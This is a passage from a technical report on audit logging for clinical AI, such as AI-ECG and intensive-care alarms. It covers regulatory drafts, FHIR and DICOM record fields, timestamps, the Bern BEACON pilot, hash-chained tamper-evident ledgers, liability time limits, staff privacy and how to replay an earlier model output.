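The draft deals most thoroughly with malfunctions. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technology association VDE, the required information is largely error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times, component identifiers and user identifiers where privacy permits. But an AI-ECG that misses a weak heart muscle usually does so without malfunctioning. The draft also lists user requests and their outcomes as triggers for logging, so a manufacturer can record every result, but how much the manufacturer records about an ordinary "negative" will depend on its own risk analysis. The draft doesn't require a particular data format and only gives an example in an annex, so two compliant products could produce logs that a hospital can't easily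 combine.

The draft of EN 18229-1, in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines the traceability that Article 12 requires. An authority or the provider must be able to verify from the logs that the system worked as the marketed version should and within its intended purpose. The definition does not require the logs to provide an account for clinicians or patients. For the invented patient, a log could meet this definition by showing that version 2.3 ran normally on a suitable ECG, without showing who read the "negative" result.

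The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. This is useful in a hospital because the system could log an event when an ECG still has no AI result after ten minutes.

The standard is not specific to any sector, so manufacturers of cardiac software will have to work out the ECG details themselves. A separate draft, EN 18229-3, covers human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists it as open for comment until 7 October 2026.

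### Carrying the record in FHIR and DICOM

Hospitals already have formats that can hold most of this information. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard for exchanging health records in small units, such as a patient, an observation or an audit event. DICOM is the standard for medical images and also has formats for ECG waveforms. The MedLog proposal suggests linking its records to FHIR units, including AuditEvent, instead of building a separate system.

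| Format | What it can hold | What an auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| FHIR Observation | The score or finding, the time it refers to, the time of its release, and whether it is preliminary, final or corrected | Who opened it |
| FHIR AuditEvent | Who did what to which record, when, and whether the action succeeded | The clinical content, which usually sits in the record that the event points to |
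| FHIR Provenance | The inputs, people and software that produced a particular record | Who read the record later, and what they did |
| DICOM ECG waveform | The samples, sampling rate, leads, filter settings and acquisition device | The AI result and everything after it |
| DICOM structured report | A finding or measurement, the images behind it, and the algorithm's name, version and parameters | Who read the report, and what happened to the patient |

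FHIR's AuditEvent and Provenance records overlap, but an audit of the invented case needs both, with identifiers that connect them. Provenance can show that AI-ECG version 2.3 produced the result from a particular recording, and an AuditEvent can show that a clinician opened that result.

Many of the useful fields are optional in both standards, so a vendor can truthfully advertise FHIR support and leave out the software version. Threshold values could go in the algorithm parameters of a DICOM report or in an agreed FHIR extension, so the hospital and vendor have to settle on one place. A contract should therefore name the individual fields and include a sample record, preferably one from a failed run.

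### What to keep from an ECG

An ECG on paper or in a PDF is a picture of the data and is a poor substitute for the numbers that the model received. The record should include or point to the following:

- **The raw waveform**, with its amplitude scale. The file stores voltages as whole numbers, and without the scale nobody can convert them back into millivolts.
- **The sampling rate.** Ten seconds at 250 samples a second gives 2,500 values per lead. Software that expects 500 a second would take them for five seconds of recording and double the heart rate.
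- **The filters.** ECG machines remove slow drift, muscle noise and interference from the mains supply, and these filters can alter the shape of the wave. Some machines filter only the display and others also filter the stored data, so the record has to say which version went to the model.
- **The lead placement.** If someone swaps the two arm electrodes, lead I turns upside down. Chest electrodes that sit too high are harder to detect afterwards, so any note by the person who made the recording is worth keeping.
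- **The acquisition device**, including its model and software version.
- **Any later processing**, such as conversion to another sampling rate, with the version of the software that did it.

A patient may have several ECGs in one visit, and the record must identify the one the model analysed. It should also hold the age and sex the model used. If a clerk entered the wrong sex on 3 March and corrected it in April, a replay from the current patient file would use a different input.

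### Images and language models

One echocardiogram contains many video clips, and the software may use only some of them, so the record needs the study, series and clip identifiers, the frames that the software measured and the scale that converts pixels into centimetres. For a CT scan, it also needs the slice thickness, the reconstruction method and the point in the heartbeat that the images show. If a technician traced or corrected a chamber's outline by hand, the record should keep both the software's outline and the technician's, because the ejection fraction depends on them.

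With a language-model adviser, the question the clinician typed may be a small part of the input. The software may add hidden instructions, extracts from the patient's record, earlier messages and passages from guidelines. The log has to contain the complete prompt as the model received it, the retrieved documents and the full answer. It also needs the exact model version and the settings, especially the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the random seed if the system uses one. If the software generates several answers and picks one by majority vote, as in MedLog's sepsis pilot, the log should keep them all.

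Retrieved documents also change. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose recording the exact section and version of each guideline and logging every update to the document collection. An auditor could then see which guidance the system had when a decision was made. Their design would also link abbreviations to standard medical concepts before the search. In cardiology, the result of that step is worth logging separately, since "MS" can mean mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, or multiple sclerosis. The proposal is sensible, but they have not built the system, so the paper provides no evidence on cost or on how well the logging works in a busy clinic.

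### The storage sum

Storage cost is a weak reason for discarding ECGs. A standard resting ECG has 12 leads, each showing the heart from a different angle. At 500 samples a second for 10 seconds, with 2 bytes for each sample, the sum is:

12 × 500 × 10 × 2 = 120,000 bytes, or 120 kB

A hospital that analyses 100,000 ECGs therefore needs 12 GB for the waveforms, which would fit on a memory stick. It should store all twelve leads, even though storing eight would save a third of the space and the machine can calculate the other four from leads I and II. Rounding in that calculation could produce slightly different numbers, and a replay should start from exactly what the model received.

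Text is just as cheap. At about six bytes a word, a prompt of 20,000 words, retrieved documents included, takes about 120 kB too.

A heart CT with 300 slices of 512 by 512 pixels, at 2 bytes a pixel, takes about 157 MB before compression, as much as 1,300 ECGs. Copying 100,000 such scans into the log would take nearly 16 TB, and the hospital's image archive already has them. The log should instead hold a reference to the scan and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data that changes if the data change. A SHA-256 hash, a common type, takes 32 bytes however large the scan is.

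The logging software computes the hash when the model reads the images. An auditor later retrieves the images from the archive, computes the hash again and compares the two. If the hashes match, the archived images are almost certainly the ones the model read. If they differ, something has changed, but the hash can't show what or restore the original.

The hash of an image file can change for a harmless reason, such as a clerk correcting a misspelled name, even though the picture stays the same. A separate hash of the pixels avoids this false alarm. Neither hash helps if the archive deletes the scan, so the hospital must keep the images for as long as it keeps the records that refer to them.

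### Four times for every piece of information

One timestamp per item is not enough to reconstruct an information state. For a blood test, there are four times to consider:

1. when it happened, meaning when a nurse took the blood
2. when the laboratory recorded the result
3. when the model read the result, if it did
4. when the clinician opened it

Health record systems often list laboratory results by the time the blood was drawn. A result that arrived in the afternoon from a morning sample then appears in the morning's column, beside decisions the clinician made hours before it arrived. An auditor who reads the chart months later may think the clinician ignored it.

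The third and fourth times also need separate entries because a model and a clinician rarely have the same information. A deterioration alarm may read a potassium value seconds after the laboratory releases it, while the doctor is with another patient. The doctor, however, can see that a patient is grey and sweating, which the alarm can't detect. Such observations will be recorded only in the notes, if at all.

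The record should also show whether each result was available and whether anyone opened it. A result is available to the clinician once it reaches the chart, even if nobody has read it. The record should leave it to the auditor to judge whether someone ought to have looked. The information state should also include tests still awaiting a result, since a doctor may reasonably postpone a decision until the result comes back.

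These records depend on accurate clocks. If an ECG machine's clock is six minutes fast, an AI result can appear to precede the recording it was based on. The ISO/IEC 24970 draft recommends a standard date format and a way to determine the time zone, which matters when the clocks go back and an hour occurs twice. Hospitals should also synchronise their devices with a common time source and log any failure to do so.

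### Stale, missing and corrected values

A stale value is an old measurement that the system still treats as current. Many models that monitor patients carry the last result forward until a new one arrives. The log may then show a potassium of 4.1 at 15:00 even though the laboratory measured it at 06:00 and nobody has checked since. Storing the sample time beside the value solves this problem.

A missing value can mean that nobody ordered the test, that the result is pending, that the sample was unusable or that a connection failed. These have different implications for an audit, but a blank cell doesn't show which one applies. Many models fill gaps with an average or a default value. The record should keep the value the model used and mark it as a substitute, or an auditor may mistake it for a measurement.

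Corrections are harder to handle. Suppose a laboratory reports a value at 10:00, the model uses it at 11:00, and the laboratory corrects it at 13:00. A replay has to use the original value, even though it was wrong. The record therefore needs the original value, the correction and the time of each. FHIR can mark an observation as corrected, and a reference can point to a particular version of it, but this helps only if the server keeps old versions.

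Logging by reference is risky because the referenced data can change. In MedLog's deployment in Bern, each record contained pointers to cells in the database, which made it easy to add logging to a working system. With such a design, if a correction overwrites a cell, the pointer leads to the new value and the log appears to show that the model received the corrected value. To prevent this, either the database must keep every version or the log must copy the value.

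### The intensive-care pilot in Bern

The Bern pilot shows how much an auditor can miss without knowing how old each input is. The University Hospital of Bern uses a system called BEACON in its intensive care unit to warn of circulatory and respiratory failure. The circulatory model turns 25 clinical variables into almost 600 statistical features, and the respiratory model turns 18 into more than 300. The software updates the data and calculates new risk scores every five minutes.

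The hospital was running a randomised trial of the alerts, and the researchers added MedLog to the arm in which staff received them. They logged every prediction over 114 days, which produced 223,840 records from 212 admissions, or about 1,056 records and 88 hours of monitoring per admission.

The most important finding is that the model predicted much lower risk when a patient's latest lactate result was old. Lactate is a substance in the blood that rises when tissues get too little oxygen. The researchers took records from the eight hours before a circulatory failure and grouped them by the age of the latest lactate result. The mean predicted risk was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old, even though all these patients were about to deteriorate.

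The model had probably learned partly from doctors' habits. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so in the training data a long gap between tests tended to mean that nobody was worried. A clinician who sees the score fall may conclude that the patient is improving, when only the age of the laboratory results has changed.

BEACON's developers had looked for this problem before deployment and found only a minor effect. But their analysis, unlike the logs from real use, excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

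The evidence comes from only one intensive care unit, and the breakdown of the lactate finding by lactate level includes just 72 patients (8,718 records) before a circulatory failure. The analysis also compares different records rather than fresh and old results for the same patient in the same condition. Patients whose doctors had stopped testing may also have had better blood pressure, which would rightly lower the score. A cleaner test would replay the stored records and change only the age of the lactate result. The researchers warn that clinicians may find a falling score reassuring, but the analysis doesn't measure whether any did.

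The logs produced three other findings:

- 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission, when a doctor is usually at the bedside anyway. The hospital stopped notifying physicians of these alarms.
- In the four hours after a circulatory alarm, the proportion of patients who had a lactate test was 74%, against 60% in comparison periods. The alarm may have prompted the tests, or doctors may have noticed the deterioration themselves. If alarms do lead to tests, the model influences the data on which its next score depends.
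- The circulatory model ranked patients by risk less accurately in women than in men. Its AUROC was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For respiratory failure, the gap was smaller (0.87 and 0.89), but accuracy fell from 0.97 in patients under 50 to 0.82 in those of 65 or older.

BEACON also illustrates why the score and what the screen showed need separate entries. After an alarm, the software silences further alarms for a period that lengthens if the patient remains at high risk. A score above the threshold may therefore produce no alarm at the bedside, and an auditor who had only the scores could wrongly blame a nurse for ignoring one.

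For each laboratory value, the Bern data include the time until the next measurement. This is useful for research, but the researchers calculated it afterwards, so nobody knew it when the model ran. Such columns should carry a label that keeps them out of the information state.

### The record for the invented patient

Here is the record for the invented patient, with the additions suggested above. It assumes that the clinician opened the result at 09:20.

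| Field | Entry | When added |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event identifier, format version, 3 March 2026, 09:14 | Start of run |
| Model | AI-ECG version 2.3, threshold 0.50 | Start of run |
| User | ECG archive, which called the model automatically | Start of run |
| Target | Patient number | Start of run |
| Inputs | 12-lead waveform with its hash, sampling rate, filters and device; age 58; female | Start of run |
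| Artifacts | Result of the signal quality check | During the run |
| Outputs | Score 0.47; finding and screen text "negative" | 09:14 |
| Outcomes | Clinician opens the result and puts off the echocardiogram | 3 March, from 09:20 |
| Outcomes | Admission with heart failure, ejection fraction 30%; linked by patient number, 77 days after the ECG | 19 May |
| Feedback | None | |

This table also leaves out a blood test for heart failure that the woman had on 3 March. The raised result arrived at 14:40, and the clinician opened it the next day.

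The model takes no blood tests as input, so it could not have used this result even at 08:00. MedLog has no field for what the clinician knew apart from the model's output, so the auditor has to reconstruct that from the laboratory system and the access log. These records show that the clinician did not have the result when the AI-ECG returned "negative" or at the later decision to put off the scan. A chart that lists both results under 3 March would wrongly suggest that the clinician had both at the time.

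But the clinician's later decision is still open to question. The result was available from 14:40, and the clinician knew about it from 4 March. Leaving the scan postponed after that was a new decision, made with different information. The AI-ECG did not run again, so MedLog would not record this decision. An auditor who looked only at AI records would study the 09:20 decision in detail and miss the one on 4 March, which may matter more.

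The admission in May and the ECG in March are linked only by the patient number and the interval between them, and the record should not imply a stronger link.

### Logging every decision or a sample

MedLog allows hospitals to keep short records of every run and collect detailed traces for only some. They can select runs at random, when a run looks risky, or for a period after a major update. The arguments for sampling are reasonable. Detailed logs take up space, can slow a system down, and contain sensitive information about patients and how individual clinicians work. An attacker could also use them to copy the model.

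A sample of records is often enough to check a whole system. Suppose a hospital runs an AI-ECG on 100,000 patients, with the same sensitivity (84.5%) and share of affected patients (7.9%) as in Anumana's validation study. The software would miss the condition in about 1,220 people. If the hospital kept a random one in ten records, it would have records for about 120 of them, enough for a fair estimate of how often the software misses the condition. But it could not reconstruct the decision for any of the other 1,100 if they asked what had happened.

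Choosing records by risk is worse for this purpose if a high score triggers the detailed log, because missed patients have low scores by definition. A rule that also kept detailed logs for scores close to the threshold would include the invented patient, who scored 0.47, but it would leave out a patient with a weak heart and a score of 0.10, whose case is more puzzling.

A hospital should log every run of an AI-ECG in full, including the waveform. Each run takes up only 120 kB, so leaving some out saves little space. The hospital should also log the full text of all language-model advice. For images, it should keep a reference and a hash for every run. For alarms that recalculate every few minutes, it should record the score, the alarm status, and the version and age of each input. Restricting access to the records addresses the privacy risk better than leaving information out. If the hospital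 has to economise, it can keep only a sample of the heat maps and other artifacts.

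## Keeping the records intact and available

A hospital may have to show, years after an ECG, that nobody has altered the log of the AI result. The people who could most easily alter it usually work for the hospital or the manufacturer, either of which could be the defendant in a claim.

### Making changes visible

The first protection is the write-only endpoint described in *A global log for medical AI*. The AI software sends its messages through it to MedLog's collector, so a hacked AI server can add entries but can't edit old ones. Corrections and later events go in as new entries. The collector's own administrators can still change the log, so it needs further safeguards.

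A digital signature shows which system wrote an entry. The system signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Database administrators should not hold the secret key, or they could alter an entry and sign it again.

A signed entry can still carry the wrong time. Synchronised clocks reduce this risk, and an outside time-stamping service can add proof by signing the entry's hash together with the service's own time. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, a "qualified" time stamp of this kind is presumed accurate.

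In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry must also change every later one to hide the change.

### A chain of three entries

Real systems use hashes such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work out by hand. This example uses a two-digit hash, calculated by multiplying the previous hash by 10, adding the score in hundredths, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The first entry uses 1 as its previous hash. The middle entry belongs to the invented patient, and the other two patients are also invented.

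| Entry | Score | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at 09:02 | 0.12 | 1 | 10 × 1 + 12 = 22 | 22 |
| 2, at 09:14 | 0.47 | 22 | 10 × 22 + 47 = 267 | 73 |
| 3, at 09:31 | 0.81 | 73 | 10 × 73 + 81 = 811 | 35 |

Suppose that after the admission in May someone changes 0.47 to 0.52, so that the clinician appears to have ignored a positive result. The auditor recalculates the second hash as 10 × 22 + 52 = 272, which leaves a remainder of 78. The stored hash is 73, so the entry has changed.

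A more careful forger also replaces the stored hash, 73, with 78. But the third entry still gives 73 as its previous hash, so the check fails there. The forger then has to rewrite the third entry, whose hash becomes 85, and every later entry. The rewritten chain is consistent, so the auditor can detect the forgery only from the signatures or from a copy of the old final hash, 35, that the forger couldn't reach.

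The check doesn't show who made the change or what the entry used to contain. But if the auditor suspects that only the score changed, they can try all 101 scores from 0.00 to 1.00 to see which give the stored hash. Here only 0.47 does. A two-digit hash is too short for real use, since changing 0.02 to 0.99 would leave the hash the same. With SHA-256, finding two entries with the same hash is practically impossible.

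A hash chain also can't reveal an entry that the software never wrote, because the entries on either side link to each other correctly. The hospital still needs the daily comparison with its list of ECGs to find missing entries. It also needs replays to find entries that were wrong from the start. If the model calculated 0.74 and a faulty gateway logged 0.47, the chain would preserve 0.47.

### ClinGuard's audit ledger

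*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital ledger that combines several of these measures. ClinGuard supervises a language-model assistant that does coordination work, such as finding a nursing-facility place for a patient leaving hospital. The assistant doesn't diagnose heart disease, but an AI-ECG log could use the same design.

Before the assistant proposes an action, ClinGuard hashes the patient data available at that moment, so nobody can add a later laboratory result undetected. The software then hashes the proposal, its own assessment and the resulting action. It puts these hashes into a short ledger entry, adds the hash of the previous entry and signs the new entry.

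The ledger is stored on the hospital's network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a privileged insider could delete entries from the end of the chain, or replace both the ledger and the software that checks it. They therefore require write-once storage, a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff, and regular publication of the latest hash to an outside witness. More frequent publication leaves less time for tampering. If the hospital publishes a hash every midnight, an insider with the signing key has until midnight to rewrite an entry from 09:14.

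They reject a blockchain for a single hospital because it would add cost without a stronger guarantee. They think shared ledgers become relevant when the parties have no common administrator, as with a hospital and a manufacturer. Even then, the two could simply send each other their latest hash every day.

The published evidence is mostly about speed. Adding an entry took less than 0.04 milliseconds whether the ledger held 100 entries or 100,000, and checking the 100,000-entry chain took 656 milliseconds and found no errors. Speed is therefore no reason to avoid a hash chain. The researchers also injected 1,500 faults into proposed actions, such as a missing prerequisite or an invented policy number. The software caught 91.1% of them in simulated patient data and 87.4% in data from real past patients. None of these faults changed stored entries, so the results don't show whether the ledger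 catches tampering.

ClinGuard has not run in live care. The tests used one workstation, no proposal passed every check, and three of the five authors are inventors on a pending patent application for the system. Hash chaining is much better established than ClinGuard, since Haber and Stornetta described it in 1991.

ClinGuard authorises no action if it can't write to its ledger. That is reasonable for a referral letter but dangerous for a deterioration alarm. A hospital that copies the design should let the alarm sound anyway and have the software hold the log entry and write it later. MedLog allows this delay, although the entry has less protection while it waits.

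### Who holds the records

Several organisations may hold parts of one decision record.

| Holder | What it usually has | Problem for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Model versions; inputs and scores if it runs the model on its own servers | It may delete them on its own schedule or go out of business |
| Hospital | The ECG, the patient's notes and any gateway log | It may be a defendant |
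| Cloud host | Stored files, backups and login records | Its contract may be with the manufacturer alone |
| Health-record vendor | The result as displayed, and the log of who opened it | A standard export may leave out the access log |

Data protection law gives a hospital some help when a contract ends. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a company that processes personal data for the hospital must delete or return it, as the hospital chooses. A hospital that carelessly chooses deletion may destroy its own evidence. HIPAA requires contractors to return or destroy patient data where feasible. The EU's Data Act gives customers who leave a cloud service at least 30 days after the switching period to retrieve their data, which is little time for a hospital that has never tried exporting it.

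The contract should therefore settle the following points:

- The manufacturer supplies the full record of any named decision within a fixed time, such as two working days, without a court order.
- Exports come in an open format, with definitions of the fields and the public keys needed to check old signatures. The hospital tests an export every year.
- The duties to keep and hand over records survive the end of the contract, a takeover or insolvency. Since an insolvent company may not honour them, the hospital also receives regular copies.
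- Deletion stops as soon as either side learns of a complaint.
- The manufacturer binds its cloud host to the same terms.

Archiving old model versions needs a term of its own.

In February 2026, the American Hospital Association asked the US government to hold AI developers that handle patient data to the same privacy and security standards as hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations*. In the same letter, it opposed a proposed HIPAA requirement to restore systems within 72 hours of a cyberattack, calling it infeasible. A hospital that can't be sure of recovering that quickly has more reason to keep a second copy of its logs elsewhere.

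### Accounts that hide the user

A complete log may still not identify a person. *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question* (Balonis, 2026) describes how this happens when a department connects an AI tool to the health record through a shared service account because that is the quickest way to get it running. The identity log then shows the account, the application log shows a request, and the vendor holds its own usage data, but even together these records don't show which person read which patient's record.

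Balonis is an executive at Kiteworks, a security company with a stake in the problem. In the company's survey of 459 security, compliance and technology professionals, half said they could not produce a complete record of AI data access within one business day. The figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how many hospitals use shared accounts.

A service account is acceptable when no person starts the run, as with the invented patient's ECG, but the hospital should give each tool its own account so that the log at least shows which software ran. When a clinician starts the run, the tool should send that clinician's identity with the request. Anyone who opens the result should use a personal login.

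### Six months of logs and years of claims

The AI Act's six-month minimum is far shorter than the time patients have to bring a claim. The table uses the EU's product liability rules, Germany's Civil Code, the Limitation Act 1980 for England and Wales, and New York's civil practice law. It assumes the invented patient learned everything relevant on the day of her admission, 19 May 2026.

| Type of claim | Ordinary time limit | Her deadline |
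|---|---|---|
| Product liability, EU | Three years from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable | 19 May 2029 |
| Negligence, Germany | Three years from the end of the year in which she knew the facts | 31 December 2029 |
| Negligence, England and Wales | Three years from the injury or from when she knew of it | 19 May 2029 |
| Medical malpractice, New York | Two and a half years from the act or the end of continuous treatment | 3 September 2028 |

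If a hospital deleted her log on 3 September 2026, she could still sue for at least two years after the log was gone. Patients often find out later than she did, and children usually have longer to sue.

Keeping each log for ten years from the date of the ECG is a sensible default. The EU's ordinary cut-off for product claims is ten years after the product goes on the market. The ECG is recorded after that date, so the log would outlast the cut-off. Germany also requires doctors to keep treatment records for ten years after treatment ends. A few claims can come later, because German law allows up to 30 years for bodily injury when the patient didn't know the facts, but keeping every log that long for these few cases is hard to justify.

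### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

EU member states must apply Directive 2024/2853 from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even without proof of negligence, and it expressly counts software as a product. National law still governs negligence by hospitals, which the directive doesn't cover.

Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a manufacturer may have to do more than hand over raw logs. A defendant can also seek disclosure from the claimant.

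Under Article 10 the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

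The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Manufacturers may have an incentive to keep no logs, since they can't disclose what they don't have. The recitals partly remove this incentive by extending the presumption for breaching safety requirements to products that lack a legally required means of logging. But this doesn't address a manufacturer that builds the logging function and then deletes the logs early, and for cardiac devices the AI Act's logging requirement only starts in August 2028. Missing logs can also hurt the manufacturer, which may need them to rebut a presumption.

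The presumptions may help patients less than they hope when a diagnosis is missed. An AI-ECG can miss a diagnosis while working as described, so a single false negative is not an obvious malfunction. A patient would have a stronger case if the log showed that the software was outdated or had accepted an unusable recording.

Article 16 gives claimants three years from the date of their knowledge to bring a claim. Article 17 sets the ten-year cut-off and extends it to 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. National laws will differ on some points, including what suspends the three-year period and whether a manufacturer can argue that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, so hospitals and manufacturers should check the national act as well as the directive.

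The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The hospital in our example was using version 2.3 in March, so the 1985 directive governs her claim. That directive has the same three-year and ten-year limits, but not the disclosure duty or the presumptions.

### Who should answer for a harmful result

In the US, doctors' organisations are trying to move liability away from their members. On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association released a framework for clinical AI liability that calls for "clear accountability" and divides responsibility among developers, physicians and health systems. According to Balonis, health systems are responsible for how they select, implement, govern and monitor AI, while physicians are responsible for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise. Under the framework, a physician's oversight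 cannot substitute for adequate evidence and system design.

The AMA also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Such a clause can make a hospital cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. The EU directive bars manufacturers from limiting their liability to the injured person by contract, but it doesn't stop one company from indemnifying another. Hospitals everywhere should check for these clauses before signing.

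The framework is a non-binding policy position. A separate AMA framework of 13 October, on AI that acts with some independence, offers a useful test. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. In the invented case, the manufacturer knew that 0.47 was close to the threshold, but its software showed only "negative". The clinician couldn't have known the score, but did know about the raised blood test from 4 March. Without the score and the access log, nobody could establish what either party knew.

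On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates went further and adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy would also make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective product harms a patient. The clinician in the hypothetical case acted in line with the AI result, so the protection for physicians who reject AI advice would not help.

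Provider groups have made a similar request to the FDA. They asked it to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI, arguing that these companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya (2026), *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups were commenting on a discussion paper the agency published in August, which is neither guidance nor policy (National Law Review (2026), *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Their request concerns language-model advisers more than a locked AI-ECG. The FDA can decide what manufacturers must test and monitor, but state law largely determines who compensates a patient.

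Industry's main worry is badly designed regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access, deter investment and let foreign competitors take the lead. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers as well as health systems. It supports basing the rules on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, with clinician oversight central to their design.

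Developers can also point out that they don't control what happens after the software delivers a result. *AI liability*, an opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, proposes that developers answer for design, performance claims and disclosure of updates, hospitals for local validation and training, and clinicians for appropriate use. This is fairer than holding the developer responsible for everything. The providers' argument is convincing for a model's accuracy, which few hospitals can test properly, but it doesn't excuse a hospital that never sent the result to anyone.

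### Privacy and the fear of surveillance

Long retention conflicts with the GDPR principles of collecting no more personal data than the purpose requires and keeping it no longer than necessary. Possible legal claims can justify keeping a decision record, but the hospital needs to state how long it will keep the record and why. It can also set different periods for different fields. For example, it might keep the waveform, score, version and access times for ten years, but delete heat maps and debugging traces after one year unless someone has complained.

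Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the links, so the hospital can store the patient's data separately and put only their hash in the chain. It can then delete the data and leave the chain intact. The remaining hash may still reveal the score, because anyone who knows the other fields can try all 101 possible scores, as the auditor did. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents this, provided the hospital deletes the number along with the data.

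Staff also have reason to object, because a log that shows who opened a result, how quickly, and who overrode it could easily be used to rank their performance. Clinicians who expect that may follow the software to avoid standing out, or open results promptly without reading them, which would make the log less useful as evidence. In Germany, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees, so a hospital there needs their agreement before it switches the log on.

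The log can also protect clinicians. In the invented case, the recorded time of the blood test helps defend the decision made at 09:20. But the same log shows what the clinician did not do afterwards, so staff are right to want rules on who may see it. A hospital should replace names with codes in routine reports and reveal a name only for a specific complaint or safety investigation, with a second person's approval. It should also record every search of the log and let clinicians see the entries about themselves.

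## Reproducing an earlier output

An auditor can't use a hash chain to detect a score that was already wrong when it was logged, so the auditor also needs a replay. The invented patient's logged score, which this report has so far rounded to 0.47, is 0.4698. When the auditor runs the stored waveform through version 2.3 again, the score is 0.4702. Whether this counts as reproducing the output depends on how closely the two scores have to match.

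### Three standards of sameness

**Identical bits** means that every binary digit of the two results matches. This standard suits questions about the software, such as whether the hospital has restored exactly the version that ran in March. A match is strong evidence because a different model or recording would almost never give the same long string of digits, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence because harmless rounding can cause one. The log has to store the score at full precision so that there are enough digits to compare.

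**Agreement within a tolerance** means the logged and replayed scores differ by no more than a set amount. It is useful for checking whether the logged score came from this model and this ECG, especially when the original machine is no longer available. The auditor should set the tolerance before the replay, so that they aren't tempted to widen it afterwards. One way to choose it is to run a few hundred test ECGs on the old and new machines while both still exist. If the largest difference between their scores is 0.0006, a tolerance of 0.001 is reasonable.

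**The same clinical recommendation** means that both scores lead to the same finding. This standard is useful for checking whether the clinician would have seen something different on the screen. It is a weak check on the record because most patients test negative, so replaying another patient's ECG would usually give a negative result too.

The standards can give different results, as the table shows for a threshold of 0.50. The top row is the invented patient, and the other two rows are also invented.

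| Logged score | Replayed score | Identical bits | Within 0.001 | Same finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4698 | 0.4702 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4998 | 0.5001 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.4698 | 0.1000 | No | No | Yes |

The audit should report both the finding and the tolerance check. An auditor who checked only the finding would accept the bottom row, where something has clearly gone wrong, and one who checked only the tolerance would overlook the flipped result in the middle row.

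When a language model gives the advice, bit-identical outputs have identical text, and outputs with the same recommendation give the same test, drug, dose and urgency. Numerical tolerance has no good equivalent for text, because two long answers may differ only in one word, such as "start" and "stop". A clinician therefore has to compare the advice, preferably without knowing which answer is the original.

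### The replay in order

1. **Retrieve the input.** The auditor uses the identifier in the decision record to find the recording, and takes the age and sex from the same record.
2. **Verify its hash.** If the hash doesn't match, the auditor has to find out why before going on. A replay of an altered recording can't confirm the logged score.
3. **Restore the model and its preprocessing.** This includes the model file, the code that filters and resamples the signal, the software libraries, the settings and the threshold. The model file should have a hash of its own. The auditor should use a separate computer, so that the replay doesn't put a new finding in the patient's chart.
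4. **Run it.** Several runs show whether the replay machine agrees with itself. It also helps to replay a few other ECGs from the same morning.
5. **Compare the results**, using the standards and tolerance chosen beforehand.
6. **Explain any difference.** The auditor changes one thing at a time, for example by borrowing a machine with the original type of processor. If the other ECGs from that morning have shifted slightly too, the machine or its libraries are probably responsible. If only this patient's score has moved, the fault is more likely to be in her recording or her log entry.

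### Why a fixed model can give a different score

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 0.470, 0.0004 and 0.0004. Working from the left, it gets 0.4704 and rounds it to 0.470. Adding the last number gives 0.4704 again, so the total is 0.470. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0008. Adding that to 0.470 gives 0.4708, which it rounds to 0.471.

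Real computers keep more digits, but the effect remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that adds eight numbers whose true total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

A neural network adds up many products, and a graphics processor divides each sum among its cores. The division isn't random. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor and got identical bits every time. But another type of processor or a new version of a software library may divide the sums differently. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for getting repeatable output from language models, but the system's guarantee doesn't cover changes of hardware, low-level software or number format.

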